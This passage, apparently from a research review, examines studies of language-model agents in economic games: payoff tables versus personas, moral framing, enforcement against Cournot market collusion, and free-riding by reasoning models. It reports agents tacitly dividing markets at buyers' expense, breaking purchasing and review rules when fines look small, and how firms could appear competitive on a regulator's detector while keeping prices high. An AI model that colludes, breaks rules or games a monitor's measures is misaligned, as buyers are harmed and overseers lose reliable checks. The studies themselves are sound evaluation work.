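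| | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| | Mistral-7B | 100% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 50.2% |

In the tragedy-favouring scenarios, the two Qwen models regularly reached an equilibrium only when the agents had no persona and could also see the payoff table. Llama and Mistral did not reach one in any condition, so personas cannot be the only reason they failed.

In the green-favouring scenarios, the same combination of showing the table and omitting personas cut Qwen2.5-32B's rate from 96.1% to 16.6% and roughly halved the rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral. With personas, showing the table lowered rates much less, and Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose slightly.

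This drop is hard to explain if agents without a persona simply follow the payoffs. The green transition is an equilibrium in these scenarios, so agents that worked out the payoffs should have been able to reach it. Perhaps some scenarios have several equilibria, and agents that cannot talk aimed for different ones and reached none. Or perhaps seeing a payoff table leads the model to play selfishly whatever the numbers are. That would fit Teo's suggestion that Qwen 2.5 models recognise a type of game and play it the way they associate with that type.

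### How the researchers counted equilibria

Manoranjan and Gaikwad report that over 99% of the equilibria that groups with personas reached were green transitions, but this figure doesn't show that the agents strongly preferred that outcome. It excludes every run without an equilibrium, including 476 of the 480 persona runs in the tragedy-favouring scenarios. In their statistical comparison of the Qwen models, the researchers also labelled each equilibrium by its scenario rather than by what the agents chose, so any equilibrium in a green-favouring scenario counted as green. With personas, the two Qwen models reached 736 equilibria, 732 of them in green-favouring scenarios. Because these groups hardly ever reached an equilibrium in the other scenarios, they would have scored about 99% on this measure whatever the agents preferred.

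For agents without personas that saw the table, the paper gives the tragedy's share of equilibria as 88.6% for Qwen2.5-32B and 39.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures do not follow the labelling rule. Qwen2.5-32B reached 88 equilibria, and 54 of them (61.4%) were in tragedy-favouring scenarios. The published 88.6% corresponds to 78 of 88, which is all but the 10 outcomes that the appendix counts as green. The 39.6% is the share for both Qwen models together (93 of 235), while Qwen2.5-7B's own share is 26.5% (39 of 147). There is still a shift towards the tragedy, but it is smaller than the published figures suggest.

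The counts of particular outcomes have a more basic problem. The appendix tables list no tragedies in any condition, so it is unclear whether the equilibria that Qwen2.5-32B reached in 90% of the tragedy-favouring runs were tragedies. For Mistral agents without personas that saw the payoff table, the appendix lists 133 green transitions but only 103 equilibria, although every green transition in those scenarios should be an equilibrium. The data on how often groups reached any equilibrium are therefore more reliable than the data on which one they reached.

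### Did identity override the incentives?

The prompt that replaced the persona described the agent as a player in a strategic game and continued, "Choose an action based on the payoff information provided." The experiment therefore compares a persona with an instruction to follow the payoffs, rather than with no instruction. Qwen agents followed the payoffs of the tragedy-favouring scenarios when told to, so this behaviour is also an effect of instructed values.

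According to the appendix, agents who saw the table were instructed to identify a Nash equilibrium, but it is unclear whether this included agents with personas. If it did, those agents followed their personas despite a direct instruction to the contrary, which would make the result more impressive. Otherwise, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the persona from the effects of two differences in instructions.

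A cleaner test would keep the persona and add an instruction to follow the payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad wrote such a prompt as one of seven versions of the personas, making the numerical payoff the agent's primary objective and limiting the persona to style. But the paper reports only that the seven versions together produced between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes per scenario on average, with no separate results for this one. If groups still missed the equilibrium with this prompt, the case that identity overrides incentives would be much stronger.

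The researchers attribute the variety of outcomes to the wording of the personas rather than to chance. But they tested whether the four models differ in how much their outcomes vary, and found no significant difference. To show that wording matters, they would need to compare the variation across the seven versions with the variation across repeated runs of a single version.

An agent that has read the embargo story already knows that polluting is profitable, and the payoff table only adds exact numbers. The researchers never changed the payoffs while keeping the story the same. The closest comparison is between the two types of scenario, which differ in both story and payoffs. When agents had personas and the payoff table, groups ended in a green transition in 75% to 99.5% of runs if the payoffs favoured it, and in none if the payoffs favoured the tragedy.

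The payoff table seems to have affected agents with personas too. In the tragedy-favouring scenarios, 28% to 58% of groups with personas chose the green transition when they saw only the story, and none did when they saw the table. If these outcome counts are right, the payoffs had a large effect, although not the one that an equilibrium requires.

An equilibrium depends on all four agents. If each independently took the payoff-favoured action 80% of the time, the group would reach the equilibrium in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of runs. A rate of 0% does not mean that every agent ignored its payoffs, because a single activist that always campaigned would prevent the equilibrium even if the other three always followed theirs. In one example from the paper, a Qwen2.5-7B industrialist with a persona chose to pollute because the table showed payoffs of 15 and 14 for it.

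In another example, the same model was given only a story about an economic crisis and chose clean production, citing sustainability and corporate responsibility. This went against the incentives in the story and arguably against a persona that prefers profitability. The persona may have influenced the choice more through how it framed the task than through its instructions. An agent playing a company director may be more likely to fall back on the responsible answers its training favours than one playing "Player 1" in a strategic game.

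The setup also made it hard for agents to follow the payoffs. Each agent had at most 256 tokens, or under about 200 words, to give its choice and explain it, while the full table holds 64 payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge that a table this size may be more than the models can process. Each game also lasted only one round, so agents couldn't learn from a bad result, as the groups in Gupta and colleagues' lake simulations could.

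### Moral situations without a moral instruction

Backmann and colleagues gave their agents a job instead of a set of values. In the prisoner's dilemma called Green Production, the agent runs a company whose household cleaner is marketed as environmentally safe. Each month it chooses between a safe formula and a cheaper, harmful one, and every customer is worth one unit of profit. In a month with 88 customers, the agent earns:

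| | Rival uses safe formula | Rival uses harmful formula |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe formula** | 44 | 22 |
| **Harmful formula** | 66 | 30 |

In the Privacy Protection context, the agent runs an AI company that can train its model on people's private data. In Contractual Reporting, the agent has signed a contract to report its earnings truthfully to a business partner but can conceal them. A neutral version of each game leaves out the moral context.

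The public goods games have similar stories. In the example rounds the paper prints, the common pool is split without first being multiplied, so an agent that pays in 93 while its partner pays nothing gets 46.5 back. Two agents that both pay in full end up with no more money between them than two that pay nothing, so a wish to raise the group's earnings gives them no reason to contribute, and only the moral reason is left.

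The researchers ran both games in all four contexts, with a scripted partner who either always cooperated or always defected, and with or without a survival threshold. Under the threshold, an agent went bankrupt if its payoff fell below 20 in any month. For example, if the market has only 76 customers, an agent that uses the safe formula against a harmful rival earns 19 and goes bankrupt. The design had 32 combinations, and each of nine models played every combination five times. The table shows the average cooperation rate, which in the public goods game is the share of the requested amount that the agent paid.

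| Model | Neutral | Moral contexts | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 28.8 |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 26.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 7.9 |

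Every model cooperated more in the moral games than in the neutral ones, which lowered some models' survival rates. GPT-4o's fell from 100% to 53.9%. Qwen3 almost always took the more profitable option and never went bankrupt.

The averages hide abrupt reversals between settings. With a partner that always cooperated, DeepSeek-R1 fully honoured the reporting contract in the public goods game but almost never did so in the prisoner's dilemma. With the same kind of partner in the public goods version of Green Production, it paid 88% of what was needed without the survival threshold and 6% with it.

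Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed even more. Against a rival that always respected privacy, it respected privacy in 100% of its decisions without the threshold and in 1.7% with it. It could have safely kept respecting privacy, since the two companies would then have split the 88 customers equally, leaving each well above the threshold of 20. The possibility of bankruptcy alone seems to have changed its behaviour. Yet the threshold made almost no difference to whether Claude honoured the contract in the public goods game with a cooperative partner (98% without it, 100% with it). With five runs per combination, the exact figures are uncertain, but gaps of 80 or 90 points are unlikely to be noise.

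### How much each factor explained

For each language model, Backmann and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict cooperation from the context, the game, the partner and the threshold. To estimate each factor's weight, they shuffled one factor at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The table gives each factor's share of the total loss of accuracy, with the shares of the three moral contexts added together. R² is the proportion of the variation in cooperation that the forest could predict in data it was not trained on.

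| Model | Moral context | Game | Partner | Survival threshold | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 24% | 8% | 2% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 26% | 15% | 2% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 28% | 23% | 3% | 0.46 |
| o3-mini | 44% | 36% | 9% | 11% | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 53% | 9% | −3% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 34% | 17% | 7% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 31% | 22% | 8% | 0.87 |
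| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 28% | 37% | 14% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 62% | 20% | 0% | 0.68 |

The context mattered most for the two GPT-4o models, while Claude depended more on how its partner behaved. These are shares of what the forest could predict, not of all the variation. For Llama, the forest predicted only about a quarter of the variation, so even its largest factor leaves most of its behaviour unexplained. (A negative share means that shuffling the factor happened to improve the predictions.)

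The small shares for survival do not prove that morality outweighs payoffs, because the threshold leaves most payoffs unchanged. A modest average importance can also coexist with the near-total reversal in Claude's treatment of privacy. The type of game changes the payoffs more than the threshold does, but it also changes the form of the choice. In the prisoner's dilemma an agent must accept or reject the moral option, while in the public goods game it can contribute part of the amount.

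To check this, the researchers counted only full contributions as moral. GPT-4o's score then fell markedly, while DeepSeek-R1's and Llama's hardly changed. Backmann and colleagues also suggest that the prisoner's dilemma makes defection look more legitimate, because the prompt has to list it as an option. None of the factors changed only the reward for defecting, so the analysis cannot show how large a reward would outweigh a moral concern.

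A moral context also differs from an instructed value, because nothing in these prompts tells the agent to be honest or to care about privacy. An agent that honours the contract is applying something it learned in training rather than an aim supplied by a persona or an instruction. MoralSim therefore tests how well a model's existing tendencies withstand payoffs that conflict with them. A model that does badly might still obey an explicit instruction to keep its promises.

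The contexts differ in more than their moral content. For most models, cooperation was highest in Contractual Reporting, where a lie harms only the partner, and lowest in Privacy Protection, where the victims are members of the public. The relationship between the players may explain this, because they are business partners in Contractual Reporting and competitors in the other two contexts.

Backmann and colleagues reworded the prompts for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in two situations each, and found that the results changed by an average of only 1.8 points. In three of these four cases, the original cooperation rate was either 100% or below 2%, which suggests that the models' choices were already clear-cut in most of the situations tested. Rewording might matter more where a model is undecided.

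### Moral wording in newer models

All nine of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, ran a related test with GPT-5.2 and other models. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with a persona that told them to maximise their long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. The options were to cooperate or defect in the standard version, and to cooperate fairly or exploit the other person for personal gain in the moralised version. The payoffs and the instruction to maximise points stayed the same.

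| Model | Change in cooperation with moralised wording (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek were statistically significant. Claude barely responded to the loaded word "exploit", but it is sensitive to how a persona is written. Its cooperation rate fell by 77.7 points when Ye and colleagues changed its persona from prose to a bullet list.

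The moral wording did not require GPT-5.2 to sacrifice payoff, either. Both copies cooperated more, so each earned 0.42 points more per round. In MoralSim, the partner followed a fixed script, so an agent could not earn more by encouraging it to cooperate. A rise in cooperation between two copies of a model is therefore weaker evidence that the model is willing to sacrifice payoff than the same rise with a scripted partner.

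Rehm's exile votes and the games of Han and colleagues come closer to testing how newer models act when instructions conflict with payoffs. In both, the effect of an instruction depended on the stakes described in the prompt.

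## Does an enforced penalty work better than a written prohibition?

Unlike the policy games and moral situations, a simulated market experiment tested ways to stop agents from following their payoffs. Researchers either banned a profitable practice in the prompt or fined agents for it. The fines and the notices explaining them greatly reduced the practice, while the written ban had little effect on average. But the notices also gave agents more specific instructions than the ban, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the fines themselves.

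### Two firms and two goods

The market comes from Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. It is a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms can each make Product A and Product B. The price of each product is

P = 100 − Q/2,

where Q is the two firms' combined output of that product. In the main version, the first firm makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the second firm has the opposite costs.

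If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. This is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. But if each firm makes only its cheaper product, it can produce 60 units, sell them for $70 each and earn $1,800. This is called market division, and it harms buyers, who get fewer goods at higher prices.

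The firms face a social dilemma. If they have divided the market, either one can earn an extra $200 in a round by making 20 units of the other's product, which cuts the other's profit to $1,200. If that leads both to compete again, each earns $356 less per round than under division. Here the agents cooperate by dividing the market, which the researchers want to prevent.

Lin and colleagues had two copies of the same model play 50 rounds without communicating or knowing when the game would end. The agents had to maximise long-run profit, and nobody told them to collude. Many of the six models tested divided the market, and a few also restricted output at buyers' expense. In one GPT-4.1 run, each firm took over one product completely. Models also divided the market when costs were $49 and $50, where competing firms would share each market almost equally, so cost differences cannot fully explain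 the division.

The prompt did hint, however, that making very little of a product, "or even none", could be justified if it raised profit. A divided market is also weak evidence of collusion, because a firm may leave an unprofitable market and never try it again. Collusion in the stricter sense requires firms to stay out because they expect retaliation. One agent's notes did mention retaliation, but *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests for enforcement directly instead of inferring collusion from market outcomes.

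### A ban and a regulator

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) used this market to compare three regimes. In the Ungoverned regime, the agents only had to maximise long-run profit. In the Constitutional regime, the prompt also contained a fixed "constitution" that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. It warned that the agents might be monitored, but breaking the rules had no consequences. In the Institutional regime, a program monitored the market and could warn, fine or suspend a firm. A notice in each firm's prompt gave its current status.

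The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the other two. They ran each of these six configurations 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

The detector uses fixed numerical rules and no language model. It tracks two measures of market division:

- **Concentration** is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. It is 0.5 if two firms share the market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it.
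- **Specialisation** is the spread of a firm's output across the two products, divided by its average output per product. It is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts and 1 if it makes only one product.

With the costs above, competition gives values of about 0.54 and 0.27. The detector also flags firms that change output in the same direction at the same time, or whose outputs stay very similar for several rounds.

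A first violation leads to a warning with no fine. Further violations bring fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. If the coordination persists, the program can suspend the firm, which then produces nothing for a set period, such as five rounds. A firm that improves for two rounds earns a credit it can use to lower its fine by one level.

### When a fine should deter

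Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which a firm that cares only about profit should stop colluding:

pS ≥ Δπ.

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion, p is the probability that the detector's evidence leads to a penalty, and S is the loss if it does. In the market above, Δπ is $1,800 − $1,444, or about $356. If a fine is the only penalty, and it falls on a firm earning $1,800, the condition requires these detection rates:

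| Fine | Loss if penalised | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $630 | 56% |
| 75% | $1,350 | 26% |
| 100% | $1,800 | 20% |

This is a simplification, because a firm may collude for several rounds before its first fine, in which case the penalty must outweigh the gains from all of those rounds. But later fines and the risk of suspension add to S.

Mistaken fines also weaken deterrence. Suppose a firm has a 60% chance of a 35% fine if it divides the market and a 20% chance if it competes. Its expected fine is $378 for dividing the market and $101 for competing. Competing saves it $277 in fines but costs it $356 in profit, so colluding is still more profitable.

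### What happened in the market

The researchers sorted the runs into collusion tiers by how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their competitive levels, from Tier 0 (no excess) to Tier 4 (severe collusion).

| Outcome | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Tier 1 (mild) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Tier 2 (moderate) | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
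| Tier 3 (strong) | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Tier 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The Institutional regime lowered the mean by 1.28 tiers compared with no rules and by 1.20 compared with the constitution, both large effects (Cohen's d of 1.28 and 1.21). The threat of a penalty alone was usually not enough, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines (nearly five per run) and 12 suspensions.

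The averages hide large differences in how the constitution affected each configuration. The table gives the mean tier, with the change from the Ungoverned regime in brackets:

| Configuration | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 (−0.80) | 1.53 (−1.67) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 (+0.67) | 2.07 (−0.86) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 (−0.07) | 1.93 (−0.87) |
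| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 (−0.13) | 1.87 (−1.73) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 (+0.07) | 1.93 (−1.20) |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 (−0.20) | 1.60 (−1.33) |

With two Grok agents, the constitution alone reduced collusion almost half as much as the Institutional regime did. With two GPT-5 Mini agents, collusion was higher with the constitution than without it. The constitution's description of market division may have given them the idea, but GPT-5 Mini showed no such increase when paired with another model. Each configuration had only 15 runs, so either change could also be partly due to chance.

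The Institutional regime had the lowest mean in all six configurations. To test whether this could be a coincidence, the researchers compared the six differences with all 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of plus and minus signs. Only two combinations have all the signs the same, so the p-value is 2/64, or about 0.031, which is the smallest value the test can give with six configurations, however large the effect. The configurations also reuse the same three models, so they provide less independent evidence than six separate models would.

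### Did the fines cause the difference?

The researchers tried several sets of penalties for the regulator and dropped those that did not reduce severe market division. They then checked the best ones on a second model family and varied the main settings of the one they chose. They fixed the rules before collecting the final data, so they did not fit the penalties to the reported runs. The paper describes no similar search for a better constitution, so the experiment compares a tuned regulator with what seems to be a first draft of a ban.

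That draft also gave mixed instructions. It prohibited "specialising on specific products while ceding others to competitors", but told each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit. Even competing firms specialise to some extent when their costs differ, and the draft did not specify how much specialisation was acceptable.

The notices in the Institutional regime were more useful. They told firms to "diversify across commodities", reported how many clean rounds they had completed and how many more they needed, and gave the other firm's status. A firm could follow this advice even if the fines did not influence it. The regime therefore changed the agents' instructions as well as their payoffs.

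A factorial design could separate the two:

| | No status notices | Status notices |
|---|---|---|
| **No fines** | Ungoverned regime | Not tested |
| **Fines** | Not tested | Institutional regime |

Running the simulation with notices but no fines would show what the advice and feedback achieve on their own, and running it with fines but no notices would show whether agents can learn from lower profits alone. A third test could use a constitution that was tuned in the same way as the penalties and included the advice to diversify.

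The detector also tracked the same two measures that determined the collusion tier, so the experiment rewarded firms for looking competitive on the measures it used to judge success. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of each product. Each firm then has half of both markets and does not specialise, so the run is in Tier 0. Yet both products sell for $70, the same price as under full market division, and each firm earns $1,500, more than the $1,444 it would earn by competing. The detector might flag the firms for producing such similar amounts, but the collusion tier would not show a problem.

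Prices or consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, would be a better test of whether the regulator helped buyers. The paper's profit figures don't settle that question. The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.6 for ungoverned firms, but this appears to compare profit from an entire run with competitive profit from one round. The two firms together earned an average of $79,829 per run, about what they would earn in 28 rounds of competition. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, ungoverned firms earned much less than they would have by competing. They may have divided the market but still produced too much to profit from doing so.

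The results may not apply to larger markets either, because there may be less collusion for a regulator to prevent. In price-setting experiments from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three agents that valued future profit raised prices 36% above the competitive level, but five raised them by only 3%.

### Fines with and without an explanation

The closest substitute for the missing comparison comes from another setting. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents checked each other's work on computer code. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing a complete record of it, but the record was always too long for the messages the agents could send. Agents earned 10 points for correctly judging whether the work was right, so they could earn points by accepting good work even though this broke the rule.

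Once both agents had accepted each other's work twice, Cahyono began deducting 10 points for each acceptance without the full record. Some pairs saw only the lower reward, while others also got an audit message that named the violation. The table shows how often both agents still broke the rule.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty alone | Penalty and message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
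| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect on violations in any model. When a message accompanied the penalty, violations fell sharply in GPT-6-Luna and slightly in DeepSeek, while Gemini's decline could be due to chance. This suggests that much of a penalty's effect can depend on the message. But there was no condition with the message alone, so it might have worked just as well without the penalty.

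The penalty was also barely large enough to matter. An agent that accepted correct work gained 10 points and lost 10, which left it no worse off than if it had rejected the work. The agents had only four more rounds to notice the change. A larger penalty over a longer period might have worked without an explanation.

Penalties can be more effective when they are used to train an agent than when they appear in its prompt. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a market of Q-learning agents, simple programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most. When researchers subtracted a penalty for high prices from the agents' reward, collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. A language-model agent with fixed weights has to identify the penalty and infer what caused it.

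Telling an agent about a fine can also backfire. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants asked to keep costs down. A rule required them to buy from environmentally certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten models complied every time and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of cases.

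The researchers then added to the prompt that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4 31B, although five models still complied every time. A cost-minimising agent would break the rule under these terms because the fine only equalled the $2,400 saving, so with an audit unlikely, the expected penalty was smaller than the gain. When the researchers described an audit as likely and raised the fine to $7,200, Gemini returned to full compliance.

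Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres where parents picked up their children late more often after a fine was introduced, apparently because they saw it as a price. The agents never paid any fines, so this was a test of wording, but it shows that a clear prohibition can work better than one with a weak penalty. The clear prohibition also worked despite a competing instruction to save money. However, the purchasing rule was easier to follow than the ban on collusion, because a supplier is either certified or not.

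Written rules could also fail badly. When the rule was phrased as information, the stated fine was small, and an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Only one model returned to full compliance when it was also instructed to obey the law whatever the user asked.

### Should the institution or the agent's values do the work?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues generalize from their market to argue that aligning groups of agents is mainly a problem of institutional design. Developers cannot be sure what a model values or whether it will follow its instructions when breaking them is profitable, and well-behaved agents can still produce harmful results together. But an institution can make compliance the most profitable choice even if nobody knows what goes on inside each agent. Its rules are also public, and people can inspect and revise them in one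 place.

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, defends a similar position using research on how human communities govern shared resources and how scientists correct one another's errors. He argues that the same agents can get very different results under different rules, so aligning each model separately is not enough. But he does not assume that institutions designed for people will work for AI agents, which can be copied or replaced and may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways, so he proposes testing matched groups of agents under different rules, including in factorial experiments. He also warns that stronger incentives may produce only superficial compliance, a risk that the collusion tier's blind spot illustrates.

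Whether a penalty works depends on what the agents value. A fine can deter the firms in the Cournot market because their prompts tell them to maximise profit. An agent with another aim may accept the loss.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of ten agents running on a Grok model. One agent, Anchor, had a persona with instructions to create conflict. In an experiment where agents could report crimes from anywhere, Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that deterrence "works only through the dispositions of the agent".

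However, the sanctions may have been too weak. The researchers estimate that intimidating another agent, the most common crime, gained an agent 80 points of influence, and that a proven report lost it 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points even when every valid report led to a sanction. That was less than the gain, so an agent that cared only about influence would also have had reason to continue. Anchor's written reasoning still supports the researchers' explanation, because Anchor treated being reported as more conflict and not as a penalty.

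An institution can avoid relying on an agent's values by making an action impossible. When the town's software refused every attempted crime, no crimes occurred, whatever Anchor's values were. Cahyono also got better results by letting agents send complete records than by fining them. After this change, pairs that had been breaking the rule accepted deliberately faulty work in at most 2 of 45 cases per model.

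But a central enforcer is only as reliable as whoever controls it, as another of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' experiments shows. The organisation hosting the town was scripted to cheat. It let its own agents commit 71 crimes, dismissed all 42 complaints and upheld all 55 false accusations against other organisations' agents. The cheating failed when each organisation could check the records itself. The researchers helped design the system that made this possible, a conflict of interest they disclose.

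Institutions also cannot detect every kind of harm. The town's software could block an assault but could not detect whether a permitted message was misleading, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues say such cases still require well-aligned models. Training may align models better than a paragraph in a prompt. The researchers cite a 2026 method in which training a model on documents about its intended behaviour reduced one measure of misaligned behaviour from 54% to 7%. That result concerns a single agent, and they also cite an Anthropic study in which agents colluded despite instructions not to.

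The constitution's failure in the Cournot market is evidence against relying on that text, but it is little evidence about trained values, because the experiment did not include a firm trained to care about buyers. Such a firm would have a reason not to charge $70 even when its market shares looked competitive.

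## Can a change of rules make self-interested agents cooperate?

The regulator in the Cournot market fined firms for cooperating at buyers' expense. Other researchers have looked for rules that get self-interested agents to cooperate for their common benefit, partly because several models trained to reason at length before answering contributed little to a public good that older models supported. Rules can solve this problem by making cooperation the more profitable choice. With enforceable contracts, groups of mostly recent models achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% in the unmodified games. Letting agents punish one another, which raises contributions among people, worked much less consistently.

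### Do reasoning models free-ride?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent first joined either a sanctioning group, whose members could reward and punish one another, or a group without that option. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them among its members. Members of the sanctioning group could then each spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing the others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the agent being punished.

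The prompts gave the agents no goal. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. The first four models in the table are ordinary language models, and the others are OpenAI reasoning models.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
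| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

Llama contributed about as much as people had in the 2006 experiment that inspired the design (18.3 tokens). In one explanation, an o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from single runs.

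Punishment can't explain much of Llama's cooperation, because its agents gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, while people punished more often than they rewarded. o3-mini at medium effort always joined the sanctioning group but contributed only about half its tokens. Since the agents chose their own group, cooperative models may simply have chosen the one with sanctions.

All of these models are now outdated, and later results don't support a simple split between reasoning models and the rest. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models without extended reasoning also defect in one-round games. In Affonso's tests, a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its reasoning ability, size or generation did. Anthropic's four frontier models all cooperated about 70% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models rarely cooperated. By comparison, people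 cooperate in about 37% of one-round prisoner's dilemmas.

Reasoning can still greatly change how much a single model cooperates. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models, most of them small. Qwen3-8B always cooperated in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but its cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points when it was prompted to reason step by step.

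Reasoning seems to make models more attentive to payoffs, which do not always favour defection. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 adjusted to their partner's strategy more than non-reasoning models did. Unlike the non-reasoning models, they also cooperated every time in a harmony game, where cooperation earns a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

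Bin Tareaf found something similar in an ultimatum game, where one agent offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. He changed the rules so that an agent earned 40 points by rejecting an offer. Only R1-Distill, the one model tested that was trained to reason, rejected nearly all offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 or more. Models that free-ride because they calculate well may therefore be the easiest to influence by changing the rules.

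### Four rules that leave the agents selfish

Tewolde and colleagues tested this idea by telling every agent to maximise its own points and then changing the rules of the game. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they counted as two models because they ran it with and without reasoning. Every model played every other in all four games, with three repetitions per combination, for more than 50,000 decisions. They left the names of the games out of the prompts so that the agents could not recall a textbook answer.

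The games included a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Both would do well at $5, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, and this reasoning leads them down to $2.

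In the unmodified games, the recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about 80% of cases.

The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- With repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and could see the last three rounds.
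- With reputation, partners changed every round, but each agent saw its new partner's recent record. A fuller version added the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- With mediation, an agent could let a mediator choose its action. The mediator's plan was public and could depend on who else had delegated.
- With contracts, the players could agree on payments to one another that depended on their actions.

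The agents themselves wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts and voted on which proposal to use, much as Rehm's GovSim agents wrote and passed their own laws. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

### How a contract or a threat changes the best choice

Suppose the players in Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 1.5 points. One player's payoffs change as follows:

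| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, no contract** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect, no contract** | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate, with contract** | 2 | 1.5 |
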